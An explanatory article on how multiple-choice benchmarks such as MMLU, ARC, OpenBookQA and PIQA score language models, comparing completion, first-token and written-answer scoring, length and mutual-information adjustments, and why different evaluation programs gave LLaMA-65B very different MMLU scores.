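# Multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models: how answers are scored and what the scores predict

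## How a language model takes a multiple-choice test

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a few possible answers, that researchers use to compare language models. MMLU, one of the best known, spans 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. ARC and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and PIQA tests practical sense about physical objects. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the right answer. Researchers can determine which answer the model picked in several ways, and these can give the same model different scores on the same questions.

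Each item on a multiple-choice test has a question, one correct answer and some distractors. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) defines distractors as plausible-sounding wrong answers meant to test for misunderstandings. The correct answer and the distractors are all called options. The format comes from American schools, where Frederick Kelly introduced it with his Kansas Silent Reading Test (Kelly, 1916). According to Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, Kelly had complained in his 1914 doctoral dissertation that teachers' marks were too subjective and that marking took too much of their time.

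### What the model puts out

A language model splits its input text, called the prompt, into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, letters or punctuation marks. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens.

To turn this into text, a program chooses one token from the list, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Hugging Face, which ran a well-known public ranking of models, explains in its blog post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* that the program may take the most probable token each time or add a little randomness. With randomness, the same prompt can produce different replies. An examiner can therefore use either the probabilities or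 the text generated from them.

The model's training determines which of the two is practical. A base model has learned only to continue text. It may well follow a bare question with a second question, because questions often came in lists in its training text. An instruction-tuned model, or chat model, is a base model trained further to follow requests and hold conversations, and it will usually reply with an answer.

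A base model can still pick up the task from examples. A few-shot prompt shows some solved questions before the one being scored, so the most likely continuation is another answer of the same kind. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running these tests, includes one such prompt in full. The prompt starts with five solved questions from ARC's harder set. The first is about which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands together (dry palms), and later ones deal with refrigerator magnets and the end of the Mesozoic era. The final question, about a boat in a river current, is followed only by the word "Answer:". The prompt contains no instructions. *OLMES* uses five examples for every benchmark because earlier analyses found that adding more rarely changes the scores much.

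### Accuracy and guessing

Accuracy is the number of correct picks divided by the number of questions. Educators call this number-right scoring. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which tries other marking schemes from education on 31 language models, notes a long-known weakness of this method, which is that guessing can raise a score because wrong answers lose no points. When the examiner takes the most probable option as the answer, the model cannot leave a question blank, so a model that knows nothing will still get some questions right.

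The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. With k options per question it is 1/k, so 25% for four options and 10% for ten. A model that always picks B also scores about 25% on a four-option test if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Scores from guessing vary more on small tests. On OpenBookQA's test set, which has 500 four-option questions, they have a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points around 25%, so a score of 28% is hard to distinguish from luck.

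Because chance levels differ, raw accuracies on tests with different numbers of options are hard to compare. The usual correction for guessing puts them on one scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The formula assumes that a model answers a share s of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random among the k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the corrected score. This score is 0 for pure guessing and 1 when every answer is correct.

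An accuracy of 40% gives a higher corrected score on a ten-option test than on a four-option test. With four options, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, or 20%. With ten, it is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.333, or 33.3%.

Negative marking, one of the schemes in *Check The Scoreboard*, also corrects for guessing. On a question with k options, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) of a point and a blank earns nothing, so a blind guess is worth zero on average. If a model answers every question and gets 40% right with four options, its average score is again 0.40 − 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20. Under negative marking, however, a model can decline to answer when it is unsure, and some models do this much more often than others.

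The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, so it doesn't account for partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question and guesses randomly between the other two would have an accuracy of 50% and a corrected score of 33%, even though it doesn't know the answer to any question. It is safer to read the corrected score as distance above chance than as the share of answers known. Benchmark results are usually reported as raw accuracy, so readers have to keep the chance level in mind.

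### Three ways to read an answer

Gu and colleagues illustrate their standard with an item from ARC's easier set: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt (A), iron (B), magma (C) and quartz (D), and the correct answer is iron.

Completion scoring, also called the cloze formulation, leaves out the list of options. The prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:", and the examiner puts each option's text after it in turn: first "basalt", then "iron", and so on. The model's answer is the option whose text it rates as the most probable continuation, and the option letters aren't used. (Comparing short options fairly with long ones is a separate problem, covered with the benchmarks that use this method.) The model never sees the options side by side, so the question reads a little oddly, asking "which of the following materials" when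 no materials follow. Gu and colleagues point out that an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense in this form.

In first-token scoring, the model is given the question, the four lettered options and then "Answer:". The examiner compares only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. If "B" has the highest of the four, iron counts as the model's answer, even if some other token is more probable. Hugging Face give a made-up case in which the most probable next token is "Zygote", which the model would have written if left to itself, but it still earns the point because the right letter ranks highest among the four. Solved examples in the prompt make such cases rarer. The method also requires the model to connect a letter with the answer printed beside it, which completion scoring does not.

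In written-answer scoring, the model sees the question and the options and writes a reply. The reply might be "B", or "The core is mostly iron, so the answer is B", or a page of reasoning with a letter at the end. A rule or a second model then finds the chosen option in the text, a step known as answer extraction. A model can fail without picking a distractor, because it may refuse, ramble, or name an option that isn't on the list. A weak model can therefore score below chance by not giving usable answers.

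All three methods are in use. As Balepur and colleagues describe, researchers read early language models' answers from probabilities because the models were poor at following instructions, and instruction tuning later made it possible to have models write their answers out. *On-Policy Self-Training* (October 2026), a paper on models that improve by training on their own output, uses both approaches on the same benchmarks. When the models it tests, from Google's Gemma 4 family, answer without reasoning first, the score comes from the probabilities of the options. When they reason first, a program reads the letter from a final line of the form "Answer: X". Every reply in the study had a readable answer line, so unreadable answers can't explain any difference between the scores before and after training.

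Companies that offer their models only over the internet often do not reveal the probabilities (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*), so the examiner can grade only the written reply.

### Why researchers use the format

If the question about the Earth's core came without options, "iron", "Fe" and "mostly iron, with some nickel" would all be right. A person can recognize all three as correct, which a program that compares strings of letters can't do. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, call this the Key Problem of testing language models: the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. Human graders can decide, but they are slow and expensive, and they make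 mistakes. Multiple choice avoids the problem by allowing only one correct response, which a program can check instantly and graders won't disagree about.

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MMLU, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) considered testing models on the text they write. They decided against it because such text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric, and built "a simple-to-evaluate test" instead. That was a good reason in 2020, but it is weaker now that a second model can compare a free answer with a reference answer, though the grader is then a language model too.

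Multiple-choice tests also work on models that can't yet do much else. Gu and colleagues observe that tasks that require writing, such as coding or worked mathematics, give less useful signals early in training and for small base models. At that stage, developers want to know whether training is on course and which of several base models is worth tuning further. *DataOrchestra* (2026), a paper on cleaning up training text, ranks the candidate answers by probability because models early in training follow instructions poorly. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to longer replies. It measures how often a base model gives the better of two prewritten responses the higher probability, on the theory that a model can tell a good response from a bad one before it can write a good one.

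The scoring methods also differ in how much computation they need. A model can score an existing text in one step, because a single run gives the probabilities at every position. Completion scoring therefore takes at most one step per option (*From Understanding to Generation*, 2025), while a written reply takes one step per token. For a four-option question, completion scoring takes at most four steps, while a written reply can take several hundred if the model reasons at length. First-token scoring takes only one step, because that step gives the probabilities of all four letters.

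### Picking an answer and producing one

People seldom ask language models multiple-choice questions. Balepur and colleagues report that 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on Hugging Face's leaderboard were multiple-choice. In a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, they estimate that users asked the model to judge or compare material they gave it in only about 7% of requests. In nearly all the others, users asked it to write something.

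A model that can pick the right answer from a list, such as iron for the Earth's core, may not be able to produce it without the list. Picking is easier, and not only because of lucky guesses. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe picking as separating a correct answer from a few particular wrong ones, and producing an answer as finding a correct one among everything the model could write. They show a question that the model DeepSeek v3 answers correctly when given the options but incorrectly when given the question alone. Teachers have seen the same thing in pupils, who can get a multiple-choice item right with an incomplete understanding that a free answer would have exposed.

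Completion scoring hides the list of options, but the examiner still supplies the word "iron", and the model only has to assign it a higher probability than "basalt", "magma" and "quartz". A model that would have written "nickel" on its own can still earn the point. In the two lettered readings, the prompt itself includes the right answer. Under all three methods, then, only experiments can settle whether a model that picks the right option could have produced the answer itself.

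## ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA: scoring each option as a continuation

The Allen Institute for AI and its partners created ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA for systems that would train on some of the questions and be tested on the rest. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3, which had no such training, on all three and used completion scoring to determine its answers. The results depend heavily on how the examiner adjusts each option's probability before ranking the options. On OpenBookQA, the choice of adjustment has changed one model's score by almost 25 points.

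### Three sets of questions

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. For *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 science questions from school tests for grades 3 to 9. Nearly all have four options, and a few have three or five. Very simple programs could answer many of the questions in earlier exam collections, so a rising score might only reflect small improvements in those programs. The researchers therefore ran two simple programs on all 7,787 questions. The 2,590 questions that both got wrong became the Challenge set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy set.

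The first program is a retrieval method. It joins the question to each option in turn, searches about 50 billion tokens of web text for the result, and picks the option with the best-matching sentence. The second program counts how often words and short phrases from the question occur within ten words of those from an option. It compares this with the frequency one would expect if the two had nothing to do with each other:

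PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. The program picks the option with the highest average.

Both programs can correctly answer a question about what a barometer measures, because many sentences on the web discuss barometers and air pressure, but they fail on "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", which has the options luster, mass, weight and hardness. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the web text states this directly, and "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness".

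"Challenge" therefore means hard for two programs from 2018, not hard for children. The two sets have almost the same mix of school grades, and Clark and colleagues did not measure how well people do. The other systems they tried scored between 20% and 27% on the Challenge set, none of them clearly above guessing, while most scored between 50% and 63% on the Easy set. The systems did poorly on the Challenge set partly because nearly all of them began by retrieving sentences much as the first filter did. The researchers meant the Challenge set to reward reasoning over several facts. In a sample they checked, a collection of 14 million science sentences held relevant knowledge for about 95% of the questions, though often spread over several sentences.

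OpenBookQA imitates an open-book exam. The "book" is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts. For *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (2018), Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues paid online workers to write 5,957 four-option questions based on these facts. One question asks which would let the most heat through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, cotton candy at a store or a Calvin Klein cotton hat. The book includes the fact that metal conducts heat, but the test taker has to know that steel is a metal. The benchmark is meant to test this ability to apply a general fact to a new situation.

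Each worker received one science fact, thought of an everyday fact to combine with it, and wrote a question that needed both. If a retrieval program or a word-association program could answer the question, the worker had to revise it. Five other workers then tried the question, and it stayed only if at least four got it right. This rule removed 2,183 of 8,140 questions. Mihaylov and colleagues looked closely at 100 questions and found that 21 did not need the science fact.

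The OpenBookQA paper puts human accuracy at close to 92%. This estimate includes a three-point deduction for sampling error, but it may still be somewhat too high because it is based on the same five answers per question that were used to decide which questions to keep.

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a system can learn physical common sense from text alone. People use this knowledge every day but seldom write it down, such as why a toothpick is a poor tool for eyeshadow. Each item has a goal and two solutions. In one item, the goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The correct solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go, so that it sucks the yolk up. In the wrong solution, you keep pushing.

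To get items about more than common objects such as forks and hammers, the researchers showed annotators how-to pages from the website instructables.com. The annotators wrote a goal, a solution that works and a "trick", a similar solution that fails. The researchers then trained the language model BERT on 5,000 of the items and removed others whose answers simple classifiers could predict from BERT's internal representation of the text. This left more than 16,000 items for training, about 2,000 for development and about 3,000 for the final test. Human accuracy on the development items was 94.9%, measured by majority vote among annotators who had passed a qualifying test. RoBERTa, the best of the trained models, reached 77.1% on the test items.

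HellaSwag, a fourth benchmark that often appears beside these three, tests whether a model can choose the best ending to a story or a set of instructions. A language model wrote the wrong endings.

### GPT-3 takes the tests without training

RoBERTa's score on PIQA came from fine-tuning, which is further training on solved questions from the benchmark. The model takes the goal with one solution at a time and outputs a number for each pair. Training on thousands of items pushes the number for the right solution above the number for the wrong one. A model trained this way can learn physical common sense, but also the habits of the people who wrote the questions.

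In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning it for each task. GPT-3 was a base model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave it prompts with no solved examples (zero-shot), with one, and with as many as would help, typically up to a limit between 10 and 100.

On most benchmarks, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, divided each option's log-probability by its number of tokens. On ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a set of English reading exams, it divided the option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", because this gave higher scores on the development questions.

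The OpenBookQA evaluation of GPT-3 also left out the book of science facts, so the model had to recall both the fact about metal and the fact about steel from its training. The benchmark therefore tested recall as well as the ability to apply a fact.

| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, several examples | Best trained system then | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
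| PIQA | 50 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 79.4 | 94.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 | not measured |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 87.2 | about 92 |

On PIQA, GPT-3 beat every system that had been trained on the task. (The paper's text gives its score without examples as 81.0%, while the table gives 80.5%.) But Brown and colleagues marked the PIQA results with an asterisk because their checks suggested that some test material might have been in GPT-3's training text. On ARC and OpenBookQA, systems trained on those tasks scored more than 20 points higher than GPT-3.

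PIQA also looks easier than it was because it has only two options. Corrected for guessing, GPT-3's scores with several examples are about 66% on PIQA, 54% on OpenBookQA and 35% on ARC-Challenge. These scores are now out of date. In the results that Gu and colleagues collected, the open model Qwen2.5-72B scored 94% or more on all three benchmarks when the prompt listed lettered options.

### Four formulas

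Suppose an option a consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, and q is the prompt with the question. The probability of the whole option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Programs work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log P(a | q) = log P(t₁ | q) + log P(t₂ | q, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A log-probability is zero for a certainty and negative for anything else, so the option closest to zero is the most probable. There are four common ways to turn this quantity into a score:

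- Summed score: log P(a | q)
- Per-token score: log P(a | q) / n, where n is the number of tokens
- Per-character score: log P(a | q) / c, where c is the number of characters
- Mutual-information score: log P(a | q) − log P(a | u), where u is a prompt without the question, such as "Answer:"

The summed score favours short options because every extra token adds a negative number. Length normalisation, used in the second and third formulas, is meant to remove this advantage, but it can overcorrect and favour long options. In "a calvin klein cotton hat", for example, a model will give "klein" a probability close to 1 after "calvin". The extra tokens then barely lower the sum but still increase the length it is divided by, which raises the average.

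EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used testing program, rejects the per-token score because it depends on how a model cuts text into tokens. Two models could give every possible text the same probability and still get different per-token scores. This matters when one compares models, because the two could rank the options differently and end up with different accuracies. Gu and colleagues consider the argument irrelevant, since the examiner only ranks the options within one model. EleutherAI's program reports accuracy under the summed score as "acc" and accuracy under the score divided by length in bytes as "acc_norm". A byte is one character in plain English text, and Gu and colleagues object that counting characters can favour "yes" over "no" merely because "yes" has one more letter.

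The mutual-information score measures how much the question raises an option's probability. It is the same kind of ratio that ARC's word-counting filter uses, but the probabilities come from a language model. It takes extra computation because the model must process each option a second time, without the question.

The mineral question shows how much the formulas can disagree. Only the character counts below are real. The log-probabilities are invented, and so are the token counts of two each for "luster" and "hardness".

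| Option | Tokens | Characters | Summed | Per token | Per character | Log-probability without the question | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| luster (correct) | 2 | 6 | −6.2 | −3.10 | −1.03 | −11.2 | 5.0 |
| mass | 1 | 4 | −3.9 | −3.90 | −0.98 | −6.9 | 3.0 |
| weight | 1 | 6 | −4.1 | −4.10 | −0.68 | −7.0 | 2.9 |
| hardness | 2 | 8 | −5.6 | −2.80 | −0.70 | −9.1 | 3.5 |

The summed score picks mass, the per-token score picks hardness, the per-character score picks weight, and only the mutual-information score picks luster, the correct answer. All four scores come from the same model, so the picks differ only because of the scoring rule. "Luster" is a rare word, so its probability stays low even after a question that points to it. But the question makes it about 148 times as probable (e to the power 5.0), compared with about 33 times for "hardness". These numbers are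 invented, and others could just as easily make the mutual-information score fail.

### Synonyms that are not on the list

A model that could answer a question correctly in its own words may still give the correct option a low probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains that a language model spreads its probability over every possible text, including all the ways to word one answer. In the paper's example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The correct option is the whirlpool bath. A model that has not seen the list may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options, and "whirlpool bath" may then get less than "puddle".

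A language model divides probability among different wordings, or surface forms, of the same idea, an effect called surface form competition. Wording alone can make a large difference. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although the two are equally good explanations.

The mutual-information score should cancel much of the penalty for rare wording, because it subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, which is also low when the wording is rare. Holtzman and colleagues replace the question with a prompt that fits the task, such as "because" for questions about causes, when they compute this second term. On OpenBookQA, with no solved examples, the largest GPT-3 model got 33.2% with the summed score, 43.8% with the per-token score and 58.0% with their version of the mutual-information score.

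A smaller GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, got only 17.2% on OpenBookQA with the summed score, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. Without the question, choosing the most probable option after the bare prompt gives an accuracy of about 10% for both the small model and the large one. The right answer is therefore usually a less common phrase than at least one of the distractors, which explains the low score. Length probably contributes, since the right answer is the longest option in 18.6% of the questions and the shortest in only 3.6%.

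To show that competition between wordings was the cause, the researchers reversed a set of cause-and-effect items. They moved the options, such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", from the end to the start and measured the probability of the same ending, "the bar closed", after each. Because the ending is the same, its wording can't favour either option, and all the formulas give the same result. The researchers concluded that competition was the main factor limiting the accuracy of the summed and per-token scores.

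The researchers state this conclusion more firmly than their figures justify. The summed score was higher on the reversed items than on the originals for four of the eight model sizes, unchanged for one and lower for three, including the largest. That model scored 83.6% on the reversed items, compared with 89.2% on the original items using the mutual-information score. The researchers attribute the difference to less natural phrasing in the reversed sentences. They may be right, but the subtraction could also work for other reasons.

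Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a way to measure the competition itself. One can't list every synonym of an option, but one can add up the probabilities of the options and see how much is left over for all other texts. Say "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if that whole 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45 and the model's pick would not change. In general, competition cannot alter the pick when

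1 − (sum of the options' probabilities) < (highest option's probability) − (second-highest option's probability)

Printing the options in the prompt, ideally with a solved example, is a simple way to raise the sum. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with six models on OpenBookQA, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. With lettered options and one example, the sum came close to 100% for every model. If competition had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen as well.

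Listing the options in the prompt raised accuracy for only some models. Two instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, did well only when the options were listed. Two base models, OPT 30B and a mid-sized GPT-3 called curie, were most accurate without the list, even though the options' total probability was lowest then. Accuracy hardly changed for the largest GPT-3 base model. On MMLU, most of the rise in total probability came from listing the options. Adding the question raised it by about 3 points on average, but raised accuracy by about 12. Listing the options mainly gives a model the allowed wordings, and the question does more to separate the right option from the rest.

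The experiment shows that the sum can't stand in for accuracy, but it doesn't show that competition is harmless. Printing the options also changes the task, because the model has to deal with a list, and a base model may lose as much from the unfamiliar format as it gains from the absence of competing synonyms.

The mutual-information score always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it usually hurt the strongest models when the prompt included the options. It also penalizes options that could answer many different questions, because they have a high probability even without a question. Wiegreffe and colleagues advise testing base models without listing the options and with an adjustment of this kind, and testing instruction-tuned models with lettered options and no adjustment.

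### Which adjustment suits which dataset

Gu and colleagues ran all four formulas on 15 base models with five solved examples in the prompt. The averages differ a good deal between datasets.

| Average accuracy of 15 models (%) | Summed | Per token | Per character | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 |
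| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 |

On OpenBookQA, the mutual-information score gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models. Even the strongest, Llama 3 70B, rose from 47% with the summed score to 69% with mutual information. On ARC-Challenge, mutual information was best for ten of the 15, but the per-character score did at least as well for four of the five strongest models. Gu and colleagues propose a standard that uses mutual information for these two datasets, where the right answer is often an unexpected word or phrase, and the per-character score for ARC-Easy, PIQA and HellaSwag.

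Length normalisation hardly matters on PIQA because the two solutions differ by only one or two words in about 60% of items, and right and wrong solutions have nearly the same lengths overall. Mutual-information scoring, however, lowers accuracy by about 13 points, probably because many wrong solutions are odd in themselves. For example, the wrong solution in an item about making an outdoor pillow is to blow into a tin can. That text is improbable with or without the goal, so subtracting its probability removes a useful clue that it is wrong. Holtzman and colleagues give a similar explanation for HellaSwag, where the wrong endings are on topic but strange.

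The mutual-information score lowers accuracy on ARC-Easy, though it raises it on ARC-Challenge, because many of the right answers in ARC-Easy are stock textbook phrases to which a model assigns high probability even without the question. This hurt GPT-3's published score. Brown and colleagues used the mutual-information score on both halves of ARC and reported 68.8% on the Easy set without examples. Holtzman and colleagues got 73.5% from a GPT-3 model of the same size with the plain summed score, though their prompt may also have differed.

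Choosing a formula because it gives the highest scores is a mild form of tuning to the test. Gu and colleagues limit this by fixing one formula per dataset for all models. On average, the fixed formula scores within about one point of each model's best formula. Without such a rule, published scores are hard to compare. For example, completion scores for Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge range from 45.9% to 54.2%, depending on the formula and the number of solved examples.

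### What a model can't do when it sees one option at a time

All four formulas score each option without showing the model the others, so "none of the above" is still meaningless. Holtzman and colleagues concede that their score doesn't help with "all of the above" either.

Comparison questions are a less obvious case. The steel spoon is the right answer to the heat question only because the other three objects conduct heat worse. If a copper pan were added to the list, the spoon might be wrong, but its score would not change. The examiner compares the scores afterwards, but the model scores each option without the others in its input.

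Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, asked annotators to label 192 ARC-Challenge questions by the reasoning they require. One label was for questions that make no sense without the options, such as "Which item below is not made from a material grown in nature?" At least one annotator applied it to 78 questions, a majority to 33, and all of them to only two. The annotators agreed so little that the share of such questions could be anywhere from a few percent to about 40%. These questions are awkward for completion scoring and would be useless in a direct-answer version of ARC, which has no options. Completion scoring can still get them right, since "a plastic spoon" is a sensible continuation of the question about materials even if the model hasn't seen the other options, which are a cotton shirt,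 a wooden chair and a grass basket.

Completion scoring also prevents the model from reasoning in writing before it rates the options. On a question about a rocket leaving Earth, for example, it can't first write down that weight depends on gravity and mass does not. This may matter little for base models. When Gu and colleagues had models reason in writing on MMLU, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored higher, while its base model scored slightly lower. Stronger models generally do better on ARC and OpenBookQA when they can see the lettered options, so completion scores increasingly understate what they can do.

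## MMLU: first-token scoring and three scores for one model

ARC, OpenBookQA and PIQA came with training questions. Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in 2020 without a large training set because they wanted to test what models had already learned from internet text. A model answers MMLU with a letter, but its score can still depend on the program used to run the test. In 2023, three programs gave LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta, scores of 63.6%, 63.7% and 48.8% on the same questions.

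### Exam questions in 57 subjects

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online. Many are practice questions for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or were written for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some subjects appear at more than one level, such as psychology, which has a high school test and a professional test. In one Professional Medicine question, the model has to pick which damaged vessel explains a man's low blood calcium after thyroid surgery.

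Each subject has five questions that serve as solved examples and at least 100 that count towards the score. There are 14,079 test questions in all, plus 1,540 for adjusting settings. (With the solved examples these add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total.)

Crowdworkers with no special training got 34.5% right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%. Where they could find results from the real exams, they used the accuracy of a test taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the medical licensing questions. Elsewhere they made an educated guess. The estimate therefore describes a panel of specialists, each near the top of their own field, and no single person could be expected to reach it. Corrected for guessing, crowdworkers score about 13% and experts about 86%.

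### Comparing four letters

MMLU's original scoring rule is first-token scoring, and it works like this:

1. The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions, with answers, about the subject.
2. Up to five solved questions from that subject follow, each with four lettered options and the right letter after "Answer:".
3. The question being scored comes last, in the same layout, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".
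4. The examiner compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and the highest of the four counts as the model's answer.

This avoids most of the problems with completion scoring. Every answer is one token long, so scores don't need to be normalised for length, and a letter has no synonyms that could take some of its probability.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes. With five solved examples, the three smaller models scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give. Small models also have trouble with the answer letters themselves, as the next section explains. The largest model scored 43.9% with the solved examples and about 37.7% without them. Corrected for guessing, the 43.9% becomes about 25%.

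UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had fine-tuned on other question sets, got the best score in the paper, 48.9%. But the first table of MMLU results mixed two scoring methods. The researchers let UnifiedQA write a reply, then took the option that shared the most tokens with that reply as its answer.

GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could spell out the acronym for the order of operations, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It also did better on college mathematics (35.0%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%), which the researchers took as a sign that it learns subjects in an odd order. I would not rely on that comparison, because a score of 35% on 100 questions has a standard error of almost five points.

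The letter probabilities also show how confident a model is. GPT-3 assigned a 97.5% probability to the answer 23 when asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain. The right answer is 46, in 23 pairs. In some subjects, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

### Shared software and a public ranking

A benchmark's questions are only a data file, so someone has to write the code that builds the prompts, runs the model and counts the right answers. Two people working separately will rarely make all the same choices. EleutherAI tried to do this work once for everybody with a testing program called the Language Model Evaluation Harness. According to Biderman and colleagues, each benchmark in the harness has a short configuration file that fixes the data, the wording of the prompt, the kind of output to collect and the way to compute the score.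 The same file works with any model.

Stanford's HELM had a similar purpose but came with its own selection of tests. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), its developers ran 30 models under standard conditions and measured bias and efficiency, among other things, as well as accuracy. They also found how much the format could matter. OPT-175B, a base model from Meta, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each ending had its own prompt, and 30.2% when the prompt listed all four endings as in an exam. The first figure would put it among the best models of the time and the second is close to guessing. (The runs differed in another way too, since only the exam version included solved examples.)

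The Open LLM Leaderboard made such scores public for thousands of models. It began in 2023 as an internal project at Hugging Face, where a team could not reproduce the published results it wanted to compare with its own. Clémentine Fourrier, who later ran the leaderboard, recalls in the Latent Space podcast interview *Benchmarks 201* that two colleagues chose the tests by looking at which ones appeared in every paper. MMLU and ARC-Challenge were obvious picks, and the early leaderboard also included HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. This choice made the tests even more popular, because anyone who released an open model now had a reason to do well on them.

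According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, more than 2 million people visited the site in ten months. Fourrier says startups sent thank-you messages because a high rank had helped them raise money.

With money at stake, some developers tuned their models to the test. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to suit the leaderboard's exact format, down to the tokens that separated parts of the prompt. The newsletter SemiAnalysis accused Hugging Face of luring open-source developers into building models that were useless in practice. Nathan Lambert, an early contributor to the leaderboard, answered in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* that it was mainly useful for finding models. A small company could pick out promising ones there and then run its own tests, and users reported models whose scores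 looked suspicious. Both can be right, since a ranking can be good enough for drawing up a shortlist even if optimizing for it produces poor models.

### Three programs and one model

Soon after the leaderboard opened, users noticed that its MMLU scores for LLaMA were far below those in Meta's paper. Hugging Face found that Meta had adapted the original MMLU code, while the leaderboard used the harness. Hugging Face then ran eight models through the original code, HELM and the harness.

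The prompts were nearly the same. The harness left out the opening line about the subject and put "Choices:" above the options. HELM and the harness wrote "Question:" before the question, and the original code did not. All three used five solved examples. The larger difference was in what they did with the model's output:

- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters.
- HELM took the token that the model would actually write next and checked whether it was the right letter.
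- The harness, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of four complete answers, each with its letter and the full text of the option.

Hugging Face's "Zygote" example shows how the original code and HELM can disagree. In an MMLU question about how glucose gets into muscle cells, the right option is A, through transporters called GLUT4, and option B is only in the presence of insulin. The probabilities below are invented.

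| Next token | Probability | Probability of the option's text after the letter | Probability of the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zygote | 0.30 | | |
| A (correct) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| All others together | 0.10 | | |

The original code gives the model a point, because A has the highest probability of the four letters. HELM gives it no point, because the model would have written "Zygote". The harness multiplies the probability of each letter by the probability of the answer text that follows. It picks B, which is wrong, because the model assigns a lower probability to writing out "GLUT4", an unusual name, than to repeating a plain phrase about insulin.

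These are the scores from the real test:

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
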